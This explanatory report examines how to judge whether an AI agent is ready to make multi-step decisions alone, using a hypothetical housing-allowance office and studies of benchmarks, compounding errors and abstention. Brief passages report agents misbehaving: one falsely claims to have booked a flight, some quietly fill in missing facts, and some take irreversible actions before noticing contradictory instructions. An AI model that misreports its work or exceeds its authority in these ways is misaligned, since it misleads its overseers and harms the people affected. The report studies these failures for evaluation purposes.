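# Judging Whether an AI Agent Is Ready for Multi-Step Autonomous Decisions

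## What readiness for autonomous decisions means

An AI agent is ready for a kind of decision when there is enough evidence to let it make that decision, under stated conditions and limits, without a person approving each case. The question is now practical because the language models inside such agents already do a good deal of ordinary office work. *AI Insights*, guidance from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology last updated in March 2026, lists drafting documents and summarising video calls among the jobs these tools do. It also says that critical decisions should not be made without human expert insight, and recommends that teams start with simple, measurable and predictable tasks.

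People often conclude that they can trust a model to decide and act alone because it translates better than it did a year ago, its drafts need less correcting, and its plain-language versions read well.

People routinely assume that a colleague who writes a clear memo probably understands the file. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes the same habit towards language models and calls it the human generalization function. Someone sees a model's answer to one question and forms a belief about how it would answer others. Such beliefs then guide where people use the model. A model can therefore beat another on every individual question and still be less effective in use, if those beliefs lead people to give it questions it cannot answer.

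*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguished formal competence, the command of language itself, from functional competence, the ability to use language for thinking and acting. It found functional competence uneven, but the models it examined are long out of date, so that finding counts for little now. The distinction still holds, and it helps show where the inference might go wrong, because a fluent letter is mainly evidence of formal competence.

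### Terms

In a single-step task, such as translating a letter, the system returns one output, which a person can read before anything depends on it. In a multi-step task, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it chooses and carries out actions. The model proposes an action, such as looking up an entry in a register, software executes it, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. Definitions vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, describe systems as more or less agentic depending on how far they act without outside control, how directly they affect their surroundings,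 how complex their goals are and how many kinds of work they can do.

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together. The guide also distinguishes the trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's steps in one run, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. In its example, a flight-booking agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

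Capability is what a system can do, and developers usually report it as average success on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed this broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that an average cannot distinguish an agent that fails on a recognisable group of tasks from one that fails at random equally often. If all the failures involve self-employed applicants, for example, an office can send those applicants to its staff, but if the failures are random, it can't tell which applicants to send. Across 15 models released over 24 months, the team found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy improved much more.

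Finally, a consequential decision is one that changes someone's money, health, rights or safety and is hard or impossible to undo. Agents seem to have made few such decisions so far. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The figures cover one provider's customers, and Claude classified each call in isolation. Still, they suggest that most experience with agents comes from work that somebody could check or reverse, so it is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with consequential decisions.

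### A housing-allowance office

A hypothetical public office pays a housing allowance, a monthly contribution to the rent of people on low incomes. It receives 20,000 applications a year. Each takes about 30 steps, from receiving the applicant's letter to sending notice of the result. The office is considering an agent that would carry out every step alone.

| Stage | Steps | What the work consists of | Single-step text tasks |
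|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 2 | Translate the letter and its enclosures | 2 |
| Extract facts | 4 | Pick out household, address, rent and income | 4 |
| Request missing papers | 4 | Compare the file with the list of required papers, write a request, send it, match the reply to the file | 1 (writing the request) |
| Check registers | 5 | Look up residence, income, tenancy, other benefits and earlier claims | 0 |
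| Apply rules | 6 | Test each condition for the allowance | 0 |
| Calculate | 4 | Work out countable income, eligible rent, monthly amount and arrears | 0 |
| Decide | 1 | Grant, refuse or refer to a caseworker | 0 |
| Pay | 2 | Enter the payment and release it | 0 |
| Notify | 2 | Write a plain-language notice and send it | 1 (writing the notice) |

Eight of the 30 steps are text tasks of a kind at which models have visibly improved. They remain as safe in the chain as they are on their own only if a person checks each result before the next step uses it. When a caseworker asks for a translation, the task ends with the caseworker reading it, but an agent that translates a letter and then extracts the rent from its own translation is relying on text that nobody has read.

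The formal decision is step 26, and by then the contents of the file have largely determined the result. Rystrøm and colleagues note that reviews of failed government automation, including the Dutch benefits scandal and MIDAS, Michigan's system for unemployment claims, often find that people focused on the deciding step at the expense of the work before and after it. Testing the office's agent by giving it a clean set of facts and asking for a yes or no would repeat that mistake.

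### From producing a text to deciding a case

A user can notice and discard a chatbot's wrong statement, but an agent's error changes something in the world, and that change outlasts the conversation. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, regard this as a difference in kind that calls for different safeguards, and the housing case supports their view in several places.

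Each step relies on the results of earlier ones, so an early error can affect the final decision. Suppose the applicant writes that her rent is 640 a month including heating, and the translation drops the last two words. The agent records 640 as the bare rent, applies the rules and does the sum correctly, and pays too much every month. Every step after the translation is correct given its input. Someone scoring the translation alone might deduct almost nothing for the omission. Even if such errors are rare at each step, a sequence of 30 steps is more likely to contain one than a single step is.

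A translator has the whole text, but an agent handling housing applications often lacks a document it needs, such as a payslip or a page of the lease. The agent must notice the gap, ask the right person for the right document, and wait. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of an instruction to "give Sarah a bonus", which doesn't specify which Sarah, how much or why. An agent that fills in these details itself makes those choices for the user without saying so. In the housing office, treating an undeclared second income as zero would be a decision about entitlement, though it would look like data entry.

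An autonomous agent's actions, including its errors, take effect before anyone reviews them. Rabanser and colleagues think that coding assistants could spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output first. In their judgment, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. At that rate, the office would mishandle 2,000 applications a year. The errors would also be hard to find afterwards, because an agent that acts on a guess usually leaves no record that it guessed.

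*Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that an operator can always restore an agent's working memory to an earlier point but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give three conditions for truly undoing an action: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. A draft notice in the agent's own folder easily meets all three. A payment to a tenant meets the first but probably not the other two, since the office cannot simply take money back out of her account and she may have spent it on rent. A wrongful refusal may be worse. The office can pay the arrears later, but if the applicant has already lost her flat, the money compensates her without getting it back.

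It is harder than it sounds to tell which actions meet these conditions. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for several hundred software tools. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, his ratings matched the draft for 75 and were stricter for 67. The exercise was small and had no independent reviewers, so it does not measure accuracy, but it does suggest that an office should itself decide how reversible each action is before an agent has to.

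The agent must also stop when it should not proceed. A translation request should nearly always produce a translation, but the right response to an application may be to question the applicant or refer the case to a caseworker. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should act; in the other, a single change to the instruction, tools or data means that it should refuse or ask. Seventeen models averaged 80.6% on the tasks where they should act and 59.1% on those where they should hold back. Several cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveller without a seat.

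In the same test, models were about as careful when a mistake would change something as when it would only produce a bad report. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the cases that involved a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the tasks were synthetic and each model tried each one only once. Still, the result gives no support for expecting a model that is careful enough with words to become more careful when money is at stake.

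### What readiness attaches to

If these differences are real, "is this model ready?" is too incomplete a question to answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies to AI the rule from older engineering fields that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence holds for the exact configuration that produced it. Readiness likewise has to be judged for a particular agent making a particular kind of decision under particular conditions.

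For the housing office, a usable statement might be that the agent, with this model version, these instructions and read access to these five registers, may grant up to 400 a month to single tenants who have one salary and complete papers, and must refer every other case. This does not allow the agent to refuse anyone, because a refusal is a different decision with different harm. Frequent referral does not count against the agent, because Pan and colleagues treat handing over a case as a success when the system detects that its reasoning lacks support. Evidence that satisfies the statement does not settle whether the law allows an automated decision of this kind.

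The statement also lapses when the office changes the model, a prompt or a tool, and the office then has to retest whatever the change affects. This applies to improvements too. The new model with the higher translation score is a new component, and the evidence the office gathered about the old model is weaker evidence about the new one. This makes it harder to justify greater trust on the basis of better text.

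People are trusted on easier terms than agents. A trained caseworker decides all sorts of applications, and nobody retests her when the forms change. This is reasonable because her employer has long experience of how people with that training go wrong, and because she does not change overnight, as an agent can after a software update. The case for trusting agents on the same terms may grow stronger as they build up service records. Stricter terms would be unnecessary for an agent that never failed on any kind of case, since it would be consistent as well as capable, and measurements of consistency and capability would coincide. The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues measured suggests that agents are some way from that point.

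Someone judging the office's agent can work in roughly this order. They first find out which tasks the reported gain covers, then calculate how errors add up over 30 steps. Next, they run the agent on whole applications and watch how it seeks facts, stops and keeps within its authority. They measure its reliability with repeated runs, check that the test is sound, and settle what error rate is acceptable and how many trials it takes to show that the agent meets it. After that, they try the agent on real applications, at first without putting its decisions into effect.

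## What a higher score on text tasks shows

A developer who says that a new model translates or drafts better than the last one is usually reporting an average. Somebody gave both models the same texts, scored the results and compared the means. What the housing office can learn from the higher mean depends on who scored the results and how many points were deducted for each kind of mistake.

### Translation

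The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a public comparison of translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round, which covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs. The organisers chose harder texts, presumably because easy ones no longer separated the best systems. For half of the pairs, professional annotators judged the output, mostly using Error Span Annotation. The annotator highlights each stretch of text that contains an error, marks the error as minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100.

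Human annotation is slow and expensive, so many of the translation scores developers publish come from automatic metrics. Older metrics count the words or letter sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Newer ones use a language model, either trained to predict annotators' scores or prompted to act as an annotator. WMT (2026) rates the metrics by how closely they match human error annotation, so an automatic score is an estimate of the score annotators would give.

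The forecast can go wrong in several ways. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), an early ranking that relied on two language models as judges, warns that developers may have tuned their systems against such judges, which would inflate the scores. The judges also read one paragraph at a time, so they could not have noticed contradictions between pages. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues collected 18,800 human error annotations to check metrics on kinds of text they weren't developed for, and found that the metrics disagreed with people there. The metrics probably weren't developed for payslips, leases and landlords' letters either.

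WMT will present its 2026 human results in Budapest at the end of October, according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. WMT planned to have annotators compare systems directly this year, an approach that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes as evaluating several translations at once. Until those results appear, the newest evidence comes from automatic scoring. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ranked this year's entries with their own metric. Machine translations that a person had corrected ranked first or second in every language pair that included them, with a mean rank of 1.3. Translations that a person wrote from scratch had a mean rank of 13.3. Today's systems may translate better than an unassisted professional, or the metric may reward a kind of polish that annotators would care about less. Kim and colleagues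 leave that question to the official human evaluation. Either way, the office has good reason to think that a machine can translate most letters well.

The office has less reason to trust the score of any single letter than the ranking of the systems. When Kim and colleagues added a consistency check to their metric, the scores of 2,726 out of 26,885 items changed, about one in ten, yet the ranking stayed the same. Those changes matter to the office because it decides individual cases.

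Suppose the office pays the allowance only to people who own no other home, and an applicant writes in informal French, "J'ai plus l'appartement de Lyon", meaning that she no longer has the flat in Lyon. Spoken French often drops the "ne" from "ne … plus", so a translator can mistranslate this as "I also have the flat in Lyon". The mistranslation is fluent English, but it makes her appear ineligible. A strong current model would probably get this sentence right, but the example shows how little such a mistake can lower a score. If her letter has 40 passages, and an annotator gives 95 to 39 of them and 30 to this one, the letter averages 93.4. A stiff translation that earned 92 throughout would score lower but would get her the allowance.

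### Simplification

Researchers usually score a plain-language version on how easy it is to read and on whether it still means the same. For ease of reading they often use a formula. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, for example, estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The readability formula does not measure meaning. "You keep the allowance if your income rises, unless it exceeds the limit by more than a tenth" scores at grade 7.8. If a model cuts everything after the comma, the grade falls to 5.2, which counts as an improvement of more than two school years. But the text no longer mentions the limit, so a tenant whose income has risen by half would think she has nothing to report.

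Scores for preserved meaning should reveal a missing exception, but in a two-page notice, one such omission lowers these scores only slightly too. To produce them, people or language models rate how much of the original meaning remains, or a program compares the words the system kept, added and deleted with human editors' choices.

Testing readers is better. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz and colleagues randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions that a model had simplified, and asked them multiple-choice questions. People who read the simplified versions got 3.9 percentage points more of the answers right. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles and 3.5 for legal texts, which are probably the closest texts in the study to a benefits notice.

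That is a gain in understanding, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute to other causes. But the questions cover only what their writers thought to ask, so a lost exception goes unnoticed unless one of the questions is about it. A tenant who fully understands an incorrect notice may also be worse off than one who was confused by the correct notice and called the office.

### Drafting

The strongest evidence that models draft well comes from GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on real products of their work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). The occupations include compliance officers and social workers, so some of the tasks are fairly close to the work of a housing office. The tasks come with reference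 files, and each went through about five rounds of expert review.

OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for the published comparison. Professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with the human expert's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, and graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the tasks. Performance at least doubled from GPT-4o in spring 2024 to GPT-5 in summer 2025. Those results are a year old. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that expert judges had preferred the model's work or called a tie in 70.9% of comparisons. Newer models have very likely scored higher.

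GDPval is much better evidence that models can do professional work than a readability formula is, because its tasks are realistic and its judges know the trade. But OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks are single-step and don't cover work in which the model would have to build up context or improve a draft after comments. OpenAI adds that real tasks don't always come with a clear instruction and the right files, and gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right thing to write. Much of the housing office's work is like this because papers are so often missing. Tests of whole freelance projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, come closer to this kind of work.

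A share of wins and ties also doesn't measure how bad the losing products were. A refusal letter that cites the wrong rule and one with an ugly table can each count as one loss. According to OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, including formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. The overall percentage combines the two, although accuracy matters more than layout to a rejected applicant.

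### The case for a general ability

A text score can be a good sign of the abilities an agent needs, even if the test leaves most of them out, as long as those abilities are correlated with the one it measures. In language models they are correlated to a considerable extent, which is the best argument for treating a text score as evidence of how well a model will act as an agent.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects results on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), compared 17 of them in pairs. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So if one model beats another at mathematics,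 it will probably beat it at coding too.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI asked how many separate dimensions are needed to describe benchmark results. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then further sums that account for what remains. The first sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and similar in size, so a model that is high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks. Epoch calls this sum general capability.

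This pattern has two possible explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent", and they have different consequences for the housing office. If the pattern is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. A model that translates better is then a better model overall, and should also read a register better. If the pattern is contingent, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. A gain in translation might then mean that the developer obtained more translation data.

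Epoch found some evidence for the contingent explanation, but calls it weak. The next component, of borderline statistical significance, had agentic tests at one end and vision and difficult mathematics at the other. Several Claude models were at the agentic end and GPT-5 was at the other, which is consistent with Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. The contingent explanation plainly applies to some systems in the translation rankings. Lumen and Wayfinder both came near the top of the ranking by Kim and colleagues. According to the titles of their papers in Machine Translate's programme, Lumen had specialised translation training and Wayfinder used an ensemble with a checking stage. Their high ranks are good evidence that they translate well, but very little evidence that they could apply a housing rule.

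The figure of 0.73 also needs some care because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Epoch AI points out that a wide range of release dates pushes correlations up. One test in its collection covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. The office, however, is choosing between models released a few months apart. Epoch's categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the correlations do not directly show how well performance in translation or drafting predicts anything else.

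Test designers would call this a question of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the quality its scores are used to describe. A general capability score has some validity as a measure of something that many benchmarks share. Using it to judge fitness to decide housing cases requires a further inference, because the score summarises only the benchmarks that people happened to build. If none of those benchmarks counts wrongful refusals, the score won't reflect them.

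### Predicting an agent's score from cheaper tests

If a few dimensions describe most differences between models, scores on simple tests should predict scores on complex ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed this idea in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 existing models to a few capability dimensions, whereas earlier researchers had usually trained a series of models of different sizes to study how performance grows with computing power. From simpler tests without agents, they could then predict how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents.

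Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) turned this into a practical tool in *PACE*. An agentic benchmark gives a model tools and scores the result of a whole run, and testing one model can cost thousands of dollars. Song and colleagues wanted 100 cheap questions that would predict a model's score on such a benchmark. They had scores for 14 models on four agentic benchmarks, and nearly 60,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks on subjects including mathematics, coding, planning, following instructions and visual puzzles.

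For each agentic benchmark they proceeded as follows:

1. Set one of the 14 models aside.
2. For every cheap question, calculate the rank correlation between the other 13 models' scores on that question and their scores as agents. Its absolute value is the question's relevance, so a question that good agents tend to get wrong is as useful as one they tend to get right.
3. Reduce the whole table of models and questions to a few underlying patterns, by a technique called singular value decomposition. A question's leverage measures how much it contributes to those patterns.
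4. Choose some of the 100 questions by relevance alone and the others by relevance multiplied by leverage.
5. Fit a regression that gives each question a weight, so that the weighted sum of a model's answers comes as close as possible to its agentic score. In symbols, the prediction is ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀, where x is the score on a question and w its weight.
6. Predict the score of the model set aside, compare it with the real one, and repeat until every model has had its turn.

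The researchers made the predictions steadier in two ways. Because an agentic benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, they repeatedly resampled those tasks and fitted the regression to all the resulting averages. They also made separate predictions from the two groups of questions and combined them.

| Agentic benchmark | Work tested | Mean error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
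|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer questions using the web and other tools | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Repair faults reported with screenshots or other images | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-bench | Write tests that expose faults | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

These are good results for 100 questions. Getting equally good predictions by running a sample of the agentic tasks cost about 100 times as much. The researchers also left each model out when they chose the questions and fitted the weights used to predict its scores, so the method had not already seen the scores it was predicting.

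Predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error in the table, about 2 points, but they also ranked the models less accurately than on any other benchmark. This suggests that the models' actual scores were within a few points of one another, in which case guessing the group's average for every model would also have come fairly close. Song and colleagues say the main signal in the results is the order of the models rather than their exact scores.

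SWE-bench Verified is a text-only test of software repair, but the questions that best predicted scores on it came largely from visual puzzles and tests of reading web pages. Ordinary coding questions contributed less because most of the models could already answer them, so they no longer separated strong models from weak ones. Visual puzzles can evidently predict skill at software repair without testing it, so training a model on them might raise its predicted score but not improve its repairs.

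This is also why PACE does not justify inferring agentic performance from translation scores. None of its 19 benchmarks tests translation. More importantly, Song and colleagues searched 60,000 questions for ones that matched agentic scores, then weighted them to improve the match. The resulting 100 questions predict agentic performance well, but that is no reason to expect the same of a test built for another purpose, such as WMT, whose organisers chose their texts to test translation. A useful experiment would be to add translation scores to the pool and see whether they receive any weight.

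### When general scores fail to predict

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can tell early in training that a model will make a good agent, and found that total scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted very little. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but follows instructions poorly, and further training turns it into the version that people use. Qin and colleagues compared the base models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs with the finished versions' scores on agentic benchmarks for software repair, terminal commands and customer service.

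Most of the correlations between scores on text tasks and scores on agent tasks were weak and negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but as a software agent it ranked alongside models that had scored above 92.

The comparison included 12 models. The scores came from developers' own reports and some were missing, so some correlations are based on fewer than 12 models. With 12 models and no true relationship, chance would produce a correlation between about −0.58 and +0.58 in 95% of samples.

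The models were also very alike on the general tests. Most scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ran from about 20 to over 60. When a predictor hardly varies, small accidents in the scores swamp whatever relationship there is. A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If two tests have a correlation r in a varied group of models, and a narrower group has only a fraction u of the spread on the first test, the correlation in the narrower group is

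r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.73 (Epoch's figure, used here for illustration) and the narrower group has a quarter of the spread, the correlation drops to about 0.26. With a true correlation of 0.26, a sample of 12 models would show a negative correlation about one time in five.

The narrow range could explain most of the weakness in the correlations. It explains the negative signs less well, since restricting the range pulls a correlation towards zero but does not by itself make it negative. The negative results are not independent, though, because the same few models appear in all of them, and one good agent with mediocre mathematics can lower several correlations at once. Later training could also have contributed, since much of what makes a model a good agent may come from training done after the base model is finished, and developers differ in how much of it they do.

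Qin and colleagues did find single-step questions that predicted agentic performance. They built the questions from successful runs by people and agents, for example by showing a model the first steps of a software repair and asking it to choose the next. Scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with scores on SWE-bench Verified. This agrees quite well with PACE. Questions built or selected to match agentic work can predict performance on it, even among fairly similar models, while ordinary total scores mostly separate models that are far apart. The leading models' translation scores are probably close together too, because WMT had to look for harder texts, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence about anything else.

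### What the office can use a prediction for

It is reasonable to try the model with the higher general score first. With a well-built set of predictive questions, the office could also estimate a model's average score on an agentic benchmark. Song and colleagues recommend similarly limited uses for developers: ranking candidates cheaply, following a model's progress in training and deciding which models to test in full. They also warn that the error may grow when a new model differs from those used to fit the predictions, so someone has to update the question set as models change. All 14 of their models ran in the same harness, and the office would use a different one.

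Even a perfect prediction of the average would not give the rate of serious errors, meaning errors that those responsible have named in advance as unacceptable in a single case. Suppose an agent is predicted to handle 90% of the office's applications correctly, give or take 4 points. Out of 20,000 applications, it would then mishandle between 1,200 and 2,800. Many of those errors might be needless referrals that take a caseworker ten minutes each. Others would be refusals of people entitled to the money. One agent might wrongly refuse 20 people a year and another 200, a difference of 0.9% of all applications, well within the prediction's margin of error. The two could even have the same average if the agent that refused more people made fewer needless referrals.

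More cheap questions would not solve this, because the regression can reproduce only what is in the scores it was fitted to. If a benchmark records each run only as a pass or a fail, the regression cannot distinguish a wrongful refusal from a needless referral. Faulty tasks in the benchmark also distort the prediction. To predict serious errors, researchers would have to define them and count them in runs by many models. Existing agentic benchmarks are small for that purpose. The version of GAIA that Song and colleagues used has 165 tasks, so an agent that makes a serious error in one task out of 200 would, on average, make fewer than one in the whole test.

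## How errors add up over many steps

An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any single step can still mishandle a large share of applications to the housing office, because each application takes 30 steps and the agent can make a mistake at any of them. That share depends mostly on step accuracy, the probability that the agent carries out one step correctly.

### Thirty steps in a row

If p is the step accuracy, the agent gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and n steps with probability

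P = pⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, the office's agent completes 74% of its 30-step applications without an error (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). About 5,200 of the 20,000 applications a year would contain at least one error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, 97% of applications would be free of errors and about 590 a year would not. To get 99% of applications free of errors, the office could allow only about one error in 3,000 steps.

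According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), this formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The paper offers the formula as an aid to intuition. None of these assumptions holds exactly in an office.

Steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation still works if one multiplies the 30 individual accuracies. Suppose 29 steps are 99.9% accurate and one step, which applies an awkward rule, is 90% accurate. The agent then completes 87% of applications without an error, and most of the faulty ones went wrong at the awkward rule. Making both translation steps perfect would raise the 87% by about 0.2 percentage points.

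Errors also tend to cluster, so the steps aren't independent. Suppose one applicant in ten has complicated circumstances, and the agent's step accuracy is 90.9% for those applicants and 99.9% for everyone else. The average over all steps is still 99%, but 88% of applications are now free of errors, compared with 74% under the simple formula. Among applicants with complicated circumstances, however, about 94% of applications contain an error.

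The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that nobody corrects errors. An agent that misreads an address may notice the mistake when the register returns no match. Some errors, such as a misspelt street name in the file notes, also never affect the result.

### What checking can do

Suppose something checks every step before the next one begins and catches 80% of the errors, and the agent then puts them right. If c is the share of errors that the check catches, the step accuracy after checking is

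p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

With p at 99% and c at 80%, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing all 30 steps without an uncorrected error is 0.998³⁰, or 94%. The office would have about 1,200 faulty applications a year instead of 5,200. This large improvement comes from a check that misses a fifth of errors, and it is probably the best reason to think that a chain of imperfect steps can be good enough. If the check catches only 40% of errors, the chance falls to 83%.

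False alarms add up by the same formula. If each check wrongly stops the agent 1% of the time, about a quarter of applications will have at least one needless stop.

A single check at the end might take less work, but errors are much harder to catch at that point. It would work as well if it still found 80% of the 26% of applications that contain an error, which would leave about 95% of all applications correct. But if the translation has dropped the words "including heating", as in the earlier example, a checker who looks only at the calculation will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, they would have to go back to the letter. The agent may also have acted on the error already, for example by asking the landlord for the wrong document.

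The value of c depends on which errors the agent makes. If a copy of the same model does the checking, it may misread a sentence the same way the agent did. A check that catches most obvious planted mistakes may also catch few of the agent's own.

### The same formula from the other end

Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from pⁿ. They ask how many steps an agent can complete before its chance of success drops to some level s. That number, the horizon H, satisfies pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

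H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | 30-step applications without an error | Horizon at 50% success, in steps | Horizon at 99% success, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 14 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 74% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 86% | 138 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 6,931 | 100 |

The higher a model's step accuracy, the more a given gain lengthens its horizon. An improvement from 80% to 81% raises the 50% horizon from 3.1 steps to 3.3, while an improvement from 98% to 99% doubles it from 34 steps to 69. Scores on a single-step benchmark can therefore appear to level off just when the length of job a model can complete is growing fastest. Sinha and colleagues show that the horizon could keep doubling at regular intervals even as the gains in step accuracy shrink.

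Small gains in accuracy can matter because errors add up over many steps. If the office's agent improved from 99% to 99.5% on each of the 30 steps, the share of faulty applications would fall from 26% to 14%. A half-point gain on a translation benchmark would not have that effect, because only two of the steps involve translation.

The two horizon columns also show how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. An agent with 99.9% step accuracy has a horizon of nearly 700 steps if half its runs may fail, but only 10 steps if no more than one run in a hundred may fail.

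### A test of execution alone

To test whether step accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues built an almost entirely repetitive task. They gave a model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary and the named words gave the model all the knowledge and planning it needed, so it could fail only by carrying out a simple instruction wrongly.

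The experiment used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Reaching it in 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so near-perfect accuracy on the first turn was a poor guide to accuracy on later turns.

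Part of the decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation. To separate that from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the record of past turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the record. Models with over 200 billion parameters nearly overcame the effect of length but were still susceptible to the errors. The researchers suggest that this happens because a language model is trained to produce the most likely continuation of the text before it, and after a series of wrong totals, the most likely continuation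 may well be another wrong total.

The effect disappeared when the researchers switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The leading models now reason before they answer, so constant step accuracy is a more plausible assumption for them than for the models in the first test. The result may not carry over completely to the housing agent, though. The reasoning traces showed that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. They could do without them because all the words and numbers in the sum were still in view. The housing agent has to rely on some of its earlier results, such as the reply it matched to a file last week.

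Asking the models to verify the previous total at each turn before adding the next number had limited benefit. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly gained, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, but only because the latest total is enough to continue a running sum. An agent handling a housing file would make new errors if it forgot the beginning.

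Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic work. The team read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like it had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that judging whether individual steps in such runs are correct is subjective. An agent that repeats a failed search may also be doing so for a reason other than self-conditioning.

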